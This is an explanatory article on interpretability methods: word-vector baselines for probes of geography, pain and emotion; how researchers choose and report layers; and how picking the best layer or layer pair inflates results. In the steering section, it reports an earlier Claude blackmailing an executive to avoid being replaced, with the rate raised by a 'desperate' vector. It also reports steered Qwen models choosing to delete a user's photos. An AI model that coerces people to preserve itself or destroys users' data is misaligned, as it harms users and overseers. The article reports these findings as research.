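Predictions with equal R² can still differ in accuracy. The entity vectors' median error was 2,448 km, compared with 1,192 km for Pythia and 758 km for Llama-2. R² is based on squared errors, so a few very large errors can outweigh many small ones. For example, the squares of 1, 1, 1 and 9 add up to 84, and the squares of 4, 5, 4 and 5 add up to 82. Errors of these sizes would give nearly the same R² on the same data, although their medians are 1 and 4.5. Pythia evidently placed most locations much more accurately than the entity vectors did, but made some very large errors.

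The entity vectors also contain information that a language model has to work out. Barenholtz looked them up by article title or database identifier, so the correct place or person was already identified, while Llama-2 received only a name. The vectors and the place names both come from Wikipedia, where an article about a town usually links to its region and nearby towns. Training a vector to predict those links encodes a good deal of geography in it. Barenholtz therefore presents the result as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the entity is known. The result doesn't show that Llama-2 relies on the same associations or could identify the entity without processing the name in context.

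### A direction for pain

Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 short first-person texts, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain, including physical injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other five are controls that describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or neutral content. One pain text is "The knife slices into my finger", and one fear text is "The footsteps behind me get closer". Every text ends with "I feel:".

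At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the controls from that of the pain texts. They then removed the directions that held half the variance among the controls. A text's score is how far its activation extends along the resulting pain direction. On held-out texts, AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across the 25 models, with a median of 0.98. Texts about injuries that explicitly cause no pain scored well below the pain texts, so the score doesn't simply measure whether a text describes an injury.

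The main analysis uses the final colon, which is the same token in all 200 texts, so the AUC at layer 0 would be 0.5. Tagliabue and colleagues also number their layers from the output of the first block. A plot of their results by layer would therefore not have shown whether the words alone were enough to produce those results.

Barenholtz addressed that question more directly with averaged word vectors, which reached a held-out AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on these texts and 0.77 to 0.80 on a second set with more rigid templates. An earlier independent review found that keyword classifiers reached at most 0.73 and 0.67 on the two sets, and concluded that the separation wasn't due to vocabulary. The results from word vectors, which also work for words absent from the training texts, contradict that conclusion.

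The models still clearly outperformed the word vectors. With the word vectors' AUC of 0.88, a random control scores higher than a random pain text 12% of the time, compared with 2% for the median model. The word vectors also separated pain from intense positive experiences poorly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, while the pain direction separated the two in every model.

### How the baseline changes the similarity to fear

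A direction that separates pain from controls might represent unpleasantness in general. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore compared it with directions for fear and negative emotion, and found low cosines of 0.12 and 0.21. In the second version of their paper, they showed that the cosines depend on what they subtract from the pain average. The control average includes the fear texts, so subtracting it also removes whatever pain and fear have in common.

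A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Each kind of text has three values, for unpleasantness, pain and fear. Neutral texts are at (0, 0, 0), pain texts at (1, 1, 0) and fear texts at (1, 0, 1). If the pain and fear directions both start from the neutral texts, their cosine is 1/2. If the pain direction instead starts from the average of the neutral and fear texts, (0.5, 0, 0.5), it becomes (0.5, 1, −0.5) and its cosine with the fear direction is 0, although none of the texts has changed.

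Barenholtz repeated all three versions of the comparison using word vectors. The table gives the average cosine for the models and the range over the three sets of word vectors.

| What is subtracted | Pain and fear: models | Pain and fear: word vectors | Pain and negative emotion: models | Pain and negative emotion: word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls for pain, neutral texts for the others | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
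| Neutral texts for all directions | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Controls for all directions | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

The word vectors give results close to the models' in every row, so neither the large overlap with fear and negative emotion nor the small remainder is specific to a language model. The cosine with sadness, however, is 0.38 in the models and only 0.10 to 0.19 in the word vectors.

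### A reply from the pain researchers

Tagliabue and colleagues responded in the third version of their paper and credited Barenholtz with inspiring their tests of word embeddings. With four sets of static vectors, they got a held-out AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, so both sides agree that averaged word vectors separate the pain texts from the controls fairly well. Tagliabue's team argues that separating the texts only requires recognising a difference in meaning between two sets of sentences, and that word vectors lack the other properties of the pain direction.

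Their main example is a set of 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, threatens or manipulates the model. In others, the user describes their own suffering, and the rest are neutral. The researchers measured the pain direction just before the model's reply and expressed the results in standard deviations. Conversations with harm aimed at the model averaged 0.43 and those about the user's suffering averaged −0.60, a gap of 1.03. The order was the same in all 25 models. With the four sets of word vectors, the gaps were 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44.

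This is evidence that the pain direction depends on more than averaged words, but the two kinds of conversation also differ in content, since one is hostile towards the model and the other is about subjects like grief or a broken arm. To control for this, the researchers rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that the user aimed the same words at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". The average word vector hardly changed, but the score on the pain direction fell by 0.39 to 0.51, about half of its rise above the neutral conversations. So the score depends partly on who the words are aimed at, although this doesn't explain the whole gap.

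It is less clear whose pain the direction represents, if anyone's. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant insulted the user and the user was about to reply, the gap was still 0.98. The direction may therefore follow whoever speaks next. Tagliabue and colleagues say they can't tell from their tests whether it represents the pain of the model, the assistant character or the next speaker.

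They also point out that the directions from their freely worded texts and template texts have a cosine of 0.61 in the models, but only 0.14 to 0.30 in the word vectors. This comparison also depends on the baseline, since starting all directions from neutral texts raises the models' cosine to 0.92. The researchers don't report the word vectors' cosine with that baseline.

### Emotions in stories that never name them

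Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and told it not to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The vectors also responded to new prompts that only implied an emotion. For example, a message about an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment activated the "desperate" vector.

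A story can avoid the word for an emotion and still contain the vocabulary that goes with it. In one of the original stories about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. Words for all of these events occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this for one part of their results, the arrangement of the emotions. They write that a simple embedding model might show a similar arrangement, and they treat theirs as a check that their vectors are sensible.

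The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories from an independent replication. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote them from the same instructions, but for only 12 emotions. The tests used 188 stories on topics absent from training. The ranges in the table cover the three sets of word vectors.

| Emotion vectors built from | AUC, one emotion against the rest | Correct choice among 12 emotions |
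|---|---|---|
| Averaged words of the training stories | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| The emotion word alone | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 8.3% |

The method in the second row needs no stories for training. The static vector for "desperate" is similar enough to the vectors for the words in a story about desperation to identify many such stories. Barenholtz found much the same in human-written Reddit comments that other people had labelled using 27 emotion categories. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUC by only about 0.01.

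These results show that the ban on emotion words doesn't rule out a vocabulary-based explanation. They don't show how much Claude adds beyond word vectors, because Barenholtz had no results from Claude or any other language model on the same stories. Choosing among 12 emotions is also easier than choosing among 171, many of which are similar to others on the list.

Sofroniew and colleagues have better evidence of computation from nearly identical prompts. In one example, a user says they feel great after taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. The dose is either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In early layers, the two prompts showed no clear difference on the "terrified" vector. In later layers, the larger dose produced a higher value, especially just before Claude's reply. If the score were only an average of word vectors, changing a "1" to an "8" would shift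 it by the same amount in an equally long text about a bank balance.

Two more prompts show the same change with depth. In early layers, an emotion's vector was active after both "feeling" and "not feeling" that emotion, but by late layers it had dropped close to zero for the negated version. The other prompt, about an anniversary party, had two versions that differed only in whether a couple's relationship had been "hard" or "good" lately. On the text the versions shared after that word, early layers showed little difference, but late layers did show one. Any difference there must have come from the earlier word through attention. Both results come from individual templates, not a large test set.

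### Effects on behaviour that word vectors cannot test

Steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, changed Claude's choices when the vector represented an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. In a scenario where an earlier version of Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it chose blackmail 22% of the time without steering. Across several versions of this test, adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common and adding "calm" made it less common.

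Barenholtz's baseline can't test for these effects, because a static vector has no later layers or output. The effects show that the direction influences the model's behaviour, but they don't establish what it represents or refute the baseline, because a direction that encodes mainly word associations could still influence the model's choices. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Claude's emotion vectors with emotions in biological systems and finds the evidence mixed. The vectors change the output, but without the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals.

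Tagliabue and colleagues steered three Qwen 2.5 models and had them choose between two buttons. They had first trained the models to stop denying having feelings. In the test of the 32-billion-parameter model, one button would delete the user's photos and the other would do nothing. The model chose deletion in 75% of trials when steered with the pain direction, 13% with random directions of the same length and 0% without steering. The model answers only with the name of a button, so an increase in pain-related words can't directly explain this result.

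However, the choices don't resemble an attempt to escape pain. When a button offered relief with no drawback, the steered model chose it less often than the unsteered one (56% compared with 86%). When the researchers asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. A direction for sadness also led to deletion in 59% of trials when the alternative did nothing. When the alternative was to turn on a lamp, it did so in only 10% of trials, compared with 83% for pain.

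It is also unclear whether the pain direction influences these models when nobody adds it artificially. In 560 trials across 140 conversations where users mistreated the model, the model never chose the harmful button. Removing the direction left replies to such conversations essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 models, though most of these replies had shown no distress to begin with.

The steering and separation results also come from different layers. At the layer where the direction best separated pain from controls, it was only about a tenth as long as the activation, so adding it had no effect. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore added it at an earlier layer, where it was about 0.6 times as long.

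## How do researchers choose the layer they report?

The right layer depends on the question. Tagliabue and colleagues measured the pain direction at one layer but steered with it at an earlier one, because adding it at the layer where it best separated the texts had no effect. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, studied which layers a probe draws on when it has access to all of them. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, studied which layers a model needs. The table compares their methods with four simpler ones.

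| Rule | Question it suits | Example | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on validation data | How well can a probe read the property where it is most readable? | Barenholtz's probes for places and dates | 24 in Llama-2-7B |
| Fixed depth | How do several models compare at the same point? | Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison of Llama-2 models | 60% of the way through |
| Final layer | What is available where the model makes its prediction? | Li, Cotterell and Sachan's logistic regression on GPT-2 | The last |
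| Learned mixture | Which layers does a probe use when it has them all? | Tenney and colleagues | Mainly 9–20 in BERT-large |
| Largest effect of an intervention | Which layers does the model's output depend on? | Hinostroza and colleagues | 8 and 16 in OLMo |
| Full curve | How does readability change, and how much is there at the start? | Leung's sentiment and negation probes | All 27 points in Gemma 3 1B |

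### Validated, fixed and final layers

Researchers who choose a layer on validation data need three sets of examples. They train a probe at every layer on the first set, use the second to pick the best layer, and score only that layer's probe on the third. Without a separate set for picking the layer, the reported score tends to be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

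Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, report a maximum of this kind. They had six Qwen and DeepSeek models argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes on the vector at the final position to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. The peak was above 90% for the best model and below 70% for the smallest ones. In describing their method, they don't mention using separate data to choose the layer.

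Near-chance accuracy at the final position in the earliest layer also doesn't rule out that the probe relies on wording. Testing this would require a probe trained on the mean of the input embeddings.

A layer that researchers have validated once can become a default. BERTScore's default for the DeBERTa model is layer 40, which its developers chose to match human judgements from WMT16, a machine-translation competition. Rizwan and colleagues used this default on news summaries, where texts that reused an article's words often scored higher than the real summary. Another layer might have done better, since the best layer for judging translations may not be the best for summaries.

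Fixing the depth before looking at any results keeps researchers from choosing a layer because it scored well by chance. The reported score will be close to the best one if the curve is flat around that depth, as it was for Gurnee and Tegmark, whose scores had levelled off by 60%. But using the same relative depth in several models assumes that they do similar things at similar points. Tenney and colleagues found some support for this in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, where the most useful layers for a task were at about the same relative depth. These are two sizes of one model, though, and the pattern may not hold for others, as the title of *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021), a study of BERT and its relatives, suggests.

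The final layer is the obvious choice when the question is about the model's output, because the model computes its prediction from that layer. Many researchers also use it as a general-purpose representation of a text, which is harder to justify because a vector that is good for predicting the next token may be a poor summary of the whole text.

### A learned mixture of layers

Tenney and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer. For each token, their probe received a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers, including layer 0:

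h = γ (s_0 h_0 + s_1 h_1 + … + s_L h_L)

The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. The probe learns them together with its classifier while BERT stays fixed. The researchers did this for eight tasks, ranging from parts of speech to coreference (deciding which expressions refer to the same thing), and summarised each set of weights by its centre of gravity:

0·s_0 + 1·s_1 + 2·s_2 + … + L·s_L

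*A Matter of Framing* (2020) uses the same summary and treats the weights as a probability distribution over layers. The centre can be misleading when the distribution is broad. In a 24-layer model, the centre is 12 whether all the weight is on layer 12 or spread equally over all 25 vectors. Tenney and colleagues found nearly equal weights for two of the more semantic tasks, so the centre did not identify a particular layer. They therefore also report how far each set of weights departs from an even spread.

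Their other measure, cumulative scoring, trains a series of probes with access to layer 0 only, then layers 0 and 1, then layers 0 to 2, and so on. Suppose the scores are 80, 90, 92 and 95. The gains from layers 1, 2 and 3 are then 10, 2 and 3, and the average layer at which a gain occurs is

(1 × 10 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3) / 15 = 1.5

This average excludes the 80 points that the probe already scored at layer 0. In BERT, the probe tagged 89% of parts of speech correctly at layer 0, so the average for that task reflects only the small gain from later layers. Readers also need the layer-0 score to interpret the average.

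Both measures give the same order for the main tasks, with parts of speech earliest, then phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. In BERT-large, however, the gains were mostly largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

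The structure of the residual stream suggests another reason. If every layer is the plain sum of the embedding and the blocks' additions, the mixture (leaving out γ) becomes

h_0 + t_1 b_1 + t_2 b_2 + … + t_L b_L, with t_k = s_k + s_(k+1) + … + s_L

When a probe takes a weighted average of layers as input, what block k adds gets the combined weight of layer k and all later layers. A probe that puts half its weight on layer 10 and half on layer 20 gives full weight to what blocks 1 to 10 added and half weight to what blocks 11 to 20 added. The embedding always gets a weight of 1. A high weight on layer 20 therefore doesn't mean that block 20 added anything useful.

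The formula is only approximate for BERT, which rescales the vector after each addition. Still, it fits Tenney and colleagues' observation that the highest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that improve the score. A probe reading there receives the useful additions from all earlier blocks. The weights also depend on vector length, because a layer whose vectors are ten times as long needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute as much.

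An average depth also hides what happens in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe on BERT's early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only at later layers, after another probe had identified Toronto as what "he" had smoked. The semantic role was therefore readable before the correct entity type, which is the reverse of the average order.

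### Is the middle better than the end?

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the habit of using the final layer by scoring every layer's output on 32 tasks. The tasks came from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of tests for vectors that represent whole texts. They covered classification (ten tasks), sentence similarity (nine), clustering (six), reranking search results (four) and classifying pairs of texts (three). The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba.

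On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had found a gain of at least 2% on 32 tasks from the same benchmark. Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer favours the intermediate layers. This bias matters for a gain of 2 points, but luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 16 points averaged over 32 tasks.

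Rizwan and colleagues also ran MTEB tasks at every depth but found a different pattern. In classification, pair classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose from the early to the middle layers, dipped at roughly 40–60% of the network's depth, and then recovered. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores rose unevenly.

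The two studies agree that the final layer is not reliably the best. Skean and colleagues would count a peak at layer 26 of 28 as an intermediate layer outperforming the last. The two studies disagree about the middle of the network.

The choice of tasks doesn't explain the disagreement well. Ten of the 15 datasets that Rizwan and colleagues list outside clustering are also on Skean and colleagues' list, including all three for classification. The retrieval tasks, which only Rizwan and colleagues used, can't have caused a dip in classification. Of Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks, 22 belong to categories in which Rizwan and colleagues saw the dip, so the average across those 32 tasks should have dipped too if the two groups' models had behaved the same way.

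Pooling could be part of the explanation. Rizwan and colleagues averaged the token vectors in their pretrained and instruction-tuned models but used the last token in their embedding models. The embedding models' scores mostly stayed level or rose slowly at mid-depth. Averaging could lower scores there because many models have an extremely long start-of-text vector in those layers, which could dominate the average. But the embedding models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate pooling. The long vector also doesn't easily explain why classification scores fell, since a linear classifier can largely ignore one dominant direction. Skean and colleagues do not state how they pooled tokens for the benchmark.

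*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026), which covers 31 models and 30 MTEB tasks, pools each layer using the model's official or recommended rule where one exists. This makes sense for judging a model as people use it, but it may put earlier layers at a disadvantage if the developers designed the rule for the final layer.

The two studies also use different models. Both include a Llama 3 model, but one has 8 billion parameters and the other has 3 billion. Skean and colleagues' detailed comparisons use much smaller models, such as Pythia with 410 million parameters, while Rizwan and colleagues' other models have 8 to 12 billion. Developers of embedding models train the final output to be useful, which would explain a late peak in those models but not in the four general-purpose models. Differences between models are a plausible explanation, but separating their effect from that of pooling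 would require running both readouts on the same models and tasks.

Skean and colleagues explain the strong middle layers by compression. They argue that these layers discard noise and keep what matters, and they measure this with prompt entropy:

H = −Σ μ_i log μ_i

Here μ_i is the share of the token vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the first few capture as much of that total as possible. The entropy is 0 if all of a text's token vectors are parallel, and log 4 (about 1.39) if they spread equally over four directions. In Pythia, entropy falls sharply in the middle of the network.

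Rizwan and colleagues also found low entropy in the middle layers, but those layers performed weakly. They conclude that the best representations appear later, once entropy has started to rise. One very long start-of-text vector can also cause low entropy by putting nearly all the squared length in a single direction. A dip in entropy is therefore a poor reason to choose a layer without testing that layer on the task.

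The best layer can also depend on whether the task concerns words or whole texts. When Rizwan and colleagues trained probes to identify the senses of individual words, accuracy recovered after the middle layers but did not exceed its early level.

### Why a high cosine doesn't make a layer unimportant

Researchers who want to know which layers matter often compare the vector that enters a layer with the one that leaves it. They score the layer as

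1 − cos(h_(ℓ−1), h_ℓ)

averaged over tokens and texts. A layer that returns its input unchanged scores 0, and removing it would make no difference. It is tempting to conclude that a layer with a score near 0 hardly matters either.

Cosines between neighbouring layers are high partly because each block adds to the vector instead of replacing it. If the addition is a tenth as long as the input and at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.995, but even a change this small relative to the input can be decisive.

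Hinostroza and colleagues add that later layers can amplify a small change, which they call a snowball effect. For example, suppose the input is (10, 0) and the model answers "yes" if the second value is above 0.5 at the end. Block A adds 0.1 to the second value. Blocks B and C then each add nine times the current second value to it.

| Block | Vector after the block | Score of the block | Final second value if the block is removed | Answer if the block is removed |
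|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0.1) | 0.00005 | 0 | No |
| B | (10, 1) | 0.004 | 1 | Yes |
| C | (10, 10) | 0.23 | 1 | Yes |

With all three blocks, the second value ends at 10 and the answer is "yes". Block A has by far the lowest score, but it is the only block whose removal changes the answer. Without amplification, its 0.1 would be too small to affect the answer. Removing either B or C alone doesn't change the answer because the other still amplifies enough.

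Hinostroza and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs, and any score above 0, however small, some transformer classifies every example correctly and has one intermediate layer with that score, lower than all the others. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong. The proof relies on later layers amplifying a subtle change, and on other layers making large changes to values that don't affect the answer, which raises those layers' scores without making them useful.

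A proof that such a network exists doesn't show how often trained models resemble it. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore removed each of 28 middle layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and tested the models on ten datasets. To measure the damage, they used

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy with all layers − chance)

counting any accuracy below chance as equal to chance. If guessing gives 25%, the full model scores 65% and the model without the layer scores 35%, the relevance is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. A negative value means that the model does better without the layer.

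Larger cosine-based scores were only loosely associated with larger losses of accuracy. The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so the score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66%, and to chance level on one set of science questions.

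The researchers also report that cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, and a substantially wrong rank, by their criterion, in 53.6%. The second figure is more useful because exact agreement is a very strict test. With 28 layers, a random order would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and even a good measure would often confuse layers with almost equal effects.

Cosine remains popular because it scores all the layers in a single pass over the data, whereas testing removal requires a pass for every layer. Removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B took an average of about 9 minutes with cosine and 4.6 hours with the accuracy measure. But the accuracy measure preserved much more of the model's ability. When the researchers used it to select layers separately for each benchmark, the pruned models averaged 67.5% accuracy across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.5% for cosine and 70.0% for the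 full model.

The effect of removing a layer depends on the task, on which other layers remain, and on whether they can adapt. Removing block 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematical instructions but only about 1% on programming instructions. After brief retraining, models missing a quarter of their layers performed about equally well regardless of how the researchers had chosen which layers to remove, and even random selection was competitive.

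Removing a whole block disrupts everything that block does, so a large loss doesn't show that the block forms the property under study. Layer 16 of OLMo could be essential for many tasks without playing a special role in sentiment, for example. Researchers need to patch or ablate the property itself to test for such a role.

### What to report about the layer

Researchers who report recovering a property from a model's activations should give enough detail for others to find the same vectors and see what the chosen layer adds. The entries below describe a hypothetical probe that predicts the latitude of places from the activations of a 28-block model.

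| Detail | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering | Layer 0 is the embeddings, layer 18 the output of the 18th block | An error of one can confuse the embeddings with the output of the first attention step |
| Token position | Last token of the name, with no text after it | A token that is the same in every prompt gives chance accuracy at layer 0 |
| Pooling | None; the input mean is a separate baseline | A single token may leave out most of the name |
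| Selection rule | Highest R² on validation data among layers 0 to 28 | A maximum on the test data is likely to be too high |
| Layer-0 value | R² of 0.45 at the last token and 0.60 for the input mean | Part of the later score may come from the words alone |
| Full curve | All 29 points, using the same examples and probe settings | Neighbouring layers may do equally well |

Suppose the probe has an R² of 0.85 at layer 18. The gain is 0.40 over layer 0 at the same token, but only 0.25 over the input mean. If layers 14 to 24 all score between 0.84 and 0.85, the result supports a claim about that whole range rather than layer 18 in particular.

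## How can choosing the layer from the data distort the result?

Even if a model's activations contain no information about a property, the best layer in a sweep will usually score above chance. Suppose a researcher sweeps 33 layers using 100 test items, half of them positive, and every probe is only guessing. Each probe's expected accuracy is 0.50, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. If the 33 scores were independent, the highest would average about 0.60, which is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 33 would have a 61% chance of reaching 0.60, compared with 3% for a layer chosen in advance.

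Real layers aren't independent, because each block adds to the vector it receives and all the probes face the same test items. A probe that is lucky at layer 17 will probably be lucky at layer 18 too. To see how much this helps, suppose that any two layers' scores have the same correlation ρ. Each score then has one part that all layers share and one part of its own, and only the second part gives the researcher anything to choose between. The average of the highest score becomes

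0.50 + 0.05 × 2.1 × √(1 − ρ)

The highest layer score averages 0.57 when the correlation between layers' scores is 0.5, and 0.53 when it is 0.9. The average falls to 0.50 only if all layers give identical scores. A larger test set also brings it closer to 0.50. With 10,000 items, the highest of 33 independent scores would average only 0.51.

### How much selection adds in practice

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) studied models of brain recordings, choosing a layer once on validation data and once on test data, and compared the two layers' test scores. Choosing on the test data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it reversed the conclusion about whether the chosen layer beat the output layer. A layer chosen on test data can never score lower on that data than the output layer, because the output layer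 is one of the candidates, but a layer chosen on validation data can.

Only part of this difference comes from luck in the test scores. Choosing the layer on validation data can also lead to a layer that really is worse, especially if the validation and test recordings come from different people. The true score of the best layer therefore probably lies between the two scores.

Layer selection matters less when neighbouring layers score almost the same. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the scores of each language model's top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015. Scores on a separate test split differed from the validation scores by an average of 4.3% and were lower in nine of the 12 models.

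Searching individual attention heads as well as layers makes a high correlation by chance more likely, because there are many more locations to choose from. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, 1,024 of them attention heads, to test whether prompts describing groups with similar survey answers also produce similar activations. At each location, Robbani correlated the distances between the groups' activations with the distances between their survey answers. With the group labels shuffled, the best head still reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in one shuffle out of 20, depending on how the groups were defined.

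For groups defined by age and political party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74 with the real labels. When Robbani chose the head on part of the data and scored it on the rest, the correlation was 0.59 to 0.63. For race and religion, it dropped from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. Choosing and scoring the head on the same data had therefore inflated both correlations, though it hadn't created the one for age and party.

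### The best match between two models

The number of candidates grows even faster when researchers compare two models, because they can pair each layer of one with each layer of the other. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, and many papers report only the highest similarity among them. This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if one learns from text and another from images. Part of the evidence is that the highest similarity across layer pairs between a language model and a vision model is greater when the language model is more capable.

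Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that taking the maximum raises this score even for unrelated models. If M is the number of layer pairs, and their chance scores have a mean of μ and a spread of at most σ, then

average of the highest score ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. The bound doesn't require the layers to be independent. It grows slowly: going from 12 to 48 layers in both models raises M from 144 to 2,304, but √(log M) only by a factor of 1.25. The actual increase may be smaller, since this is an upper limit. In a simulation with random vectors in place of activations, the highest score was nevertheless clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

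Width, the number of values in each activation, can separately raise the chance score μ of every layer pair. Gröger and colleagues show this for CKA, the comparison of similarity patterns that Holmström and colleagues used between languages. Each pattern includes every item's similarity to itself. Very wide vectors for unrelated items are nearly at right angles, so in both models each item resembles little except itself. The two patterns then match even if the models have nothing in common. For n items and purely random vectors of width d, CKA averages about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects raise their scores.

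Counting shared neighbours avoids the effect of width. Researchers find each item's k nearest neighbours in both models and calculate the average share that the two lists have in common. The share expected by chance is k/(n − 1) whatever the width, which is just under 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

### Finding the maximum again in every shuffle

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by comparing the reported maximum with maxima from shuffled data. The following procedure is for a language model given captions and a vision model given the matching images.

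1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the images so that each caption has a random partner, using the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Recalculate the similarity for every pair of layers and record the new highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort the 201 highest scores, including T. The 191st is the threshold τ for a 5% error rate, and the p-value is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as T.
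6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below the threshold.

For example, if T is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. Identical representations still score 1.

Step 3 has to search for the maximum again because a different layer pair can have the highest score in each shuffle. Recalculating only the original best pair would compare the best of 1,024 scores with ordinary single scores. In the 33-layer example, a single guessing probe reaches an accuracy of 0.59 less than 5% of the time, but the best of 33 independent ones does so 78% of the time. Using 0.59 as the threshold for the best layer would therefore report a signal in most experiments that contain none. The best layer would need an accuracy of 0.66 to be significant at the 5% level.

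If the layers' scores are correlated, the correct threshold is lower. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves that correlation, so the resulting threshold accounts for it and the researcher doesn't have to estimate it separately.

The same procedure works for a probe sweep. For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher retrains the probe at every layer and records the highest accuracy. With 33 layers and 200 shuffles, that means training 6,600 probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a shortcut for ridge regression, the penalised linear regression that Gurnee and Tegmark used for places and dates. Ridge regression's held-out predictions equal a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the researcher can calculate the matrix once for each layer and fold, then multiply it by each new set of shuffled labels. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 shuffles at 24 layers would take seconds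 on a laptop.

### What remained of the claimed convergence

Gröger and colleagues applied their procedure to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. Unbiased CKA already corrects for the average score expected by chance.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
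|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Calibration weakened the growth of CKA with capability, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that the overall arrangement converges. For ordinary CKA, however, a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one.

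Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the calibration itself can remove or even reverse a trend. The chance score for CKA differs between layers. With n items, its average is

√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

where D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the two layers' activations spread. With 1,024 items, layers with 5 and 20 effective dimensions have a chance score of 0.01, and layers with 50 and 200 have one of 0.10. The threshold for the maximum depends mostly on the layer pairs with the highest chance scores, which may not be the pairs that match best.

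Suppose the highest CKA between any layer of a language model and any layer of a vision model is 0.30 for a small language model and 0.35 for a large one. If other layers raise the threshold to 0.10 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one, the calibrated scores are 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 for the small model and 0.10/0.75 = 0.13 for the large one. The large model now appears less similar to the vision model, although its highest CKA is higher and the chance score at the matching layers may be the same for both language models.

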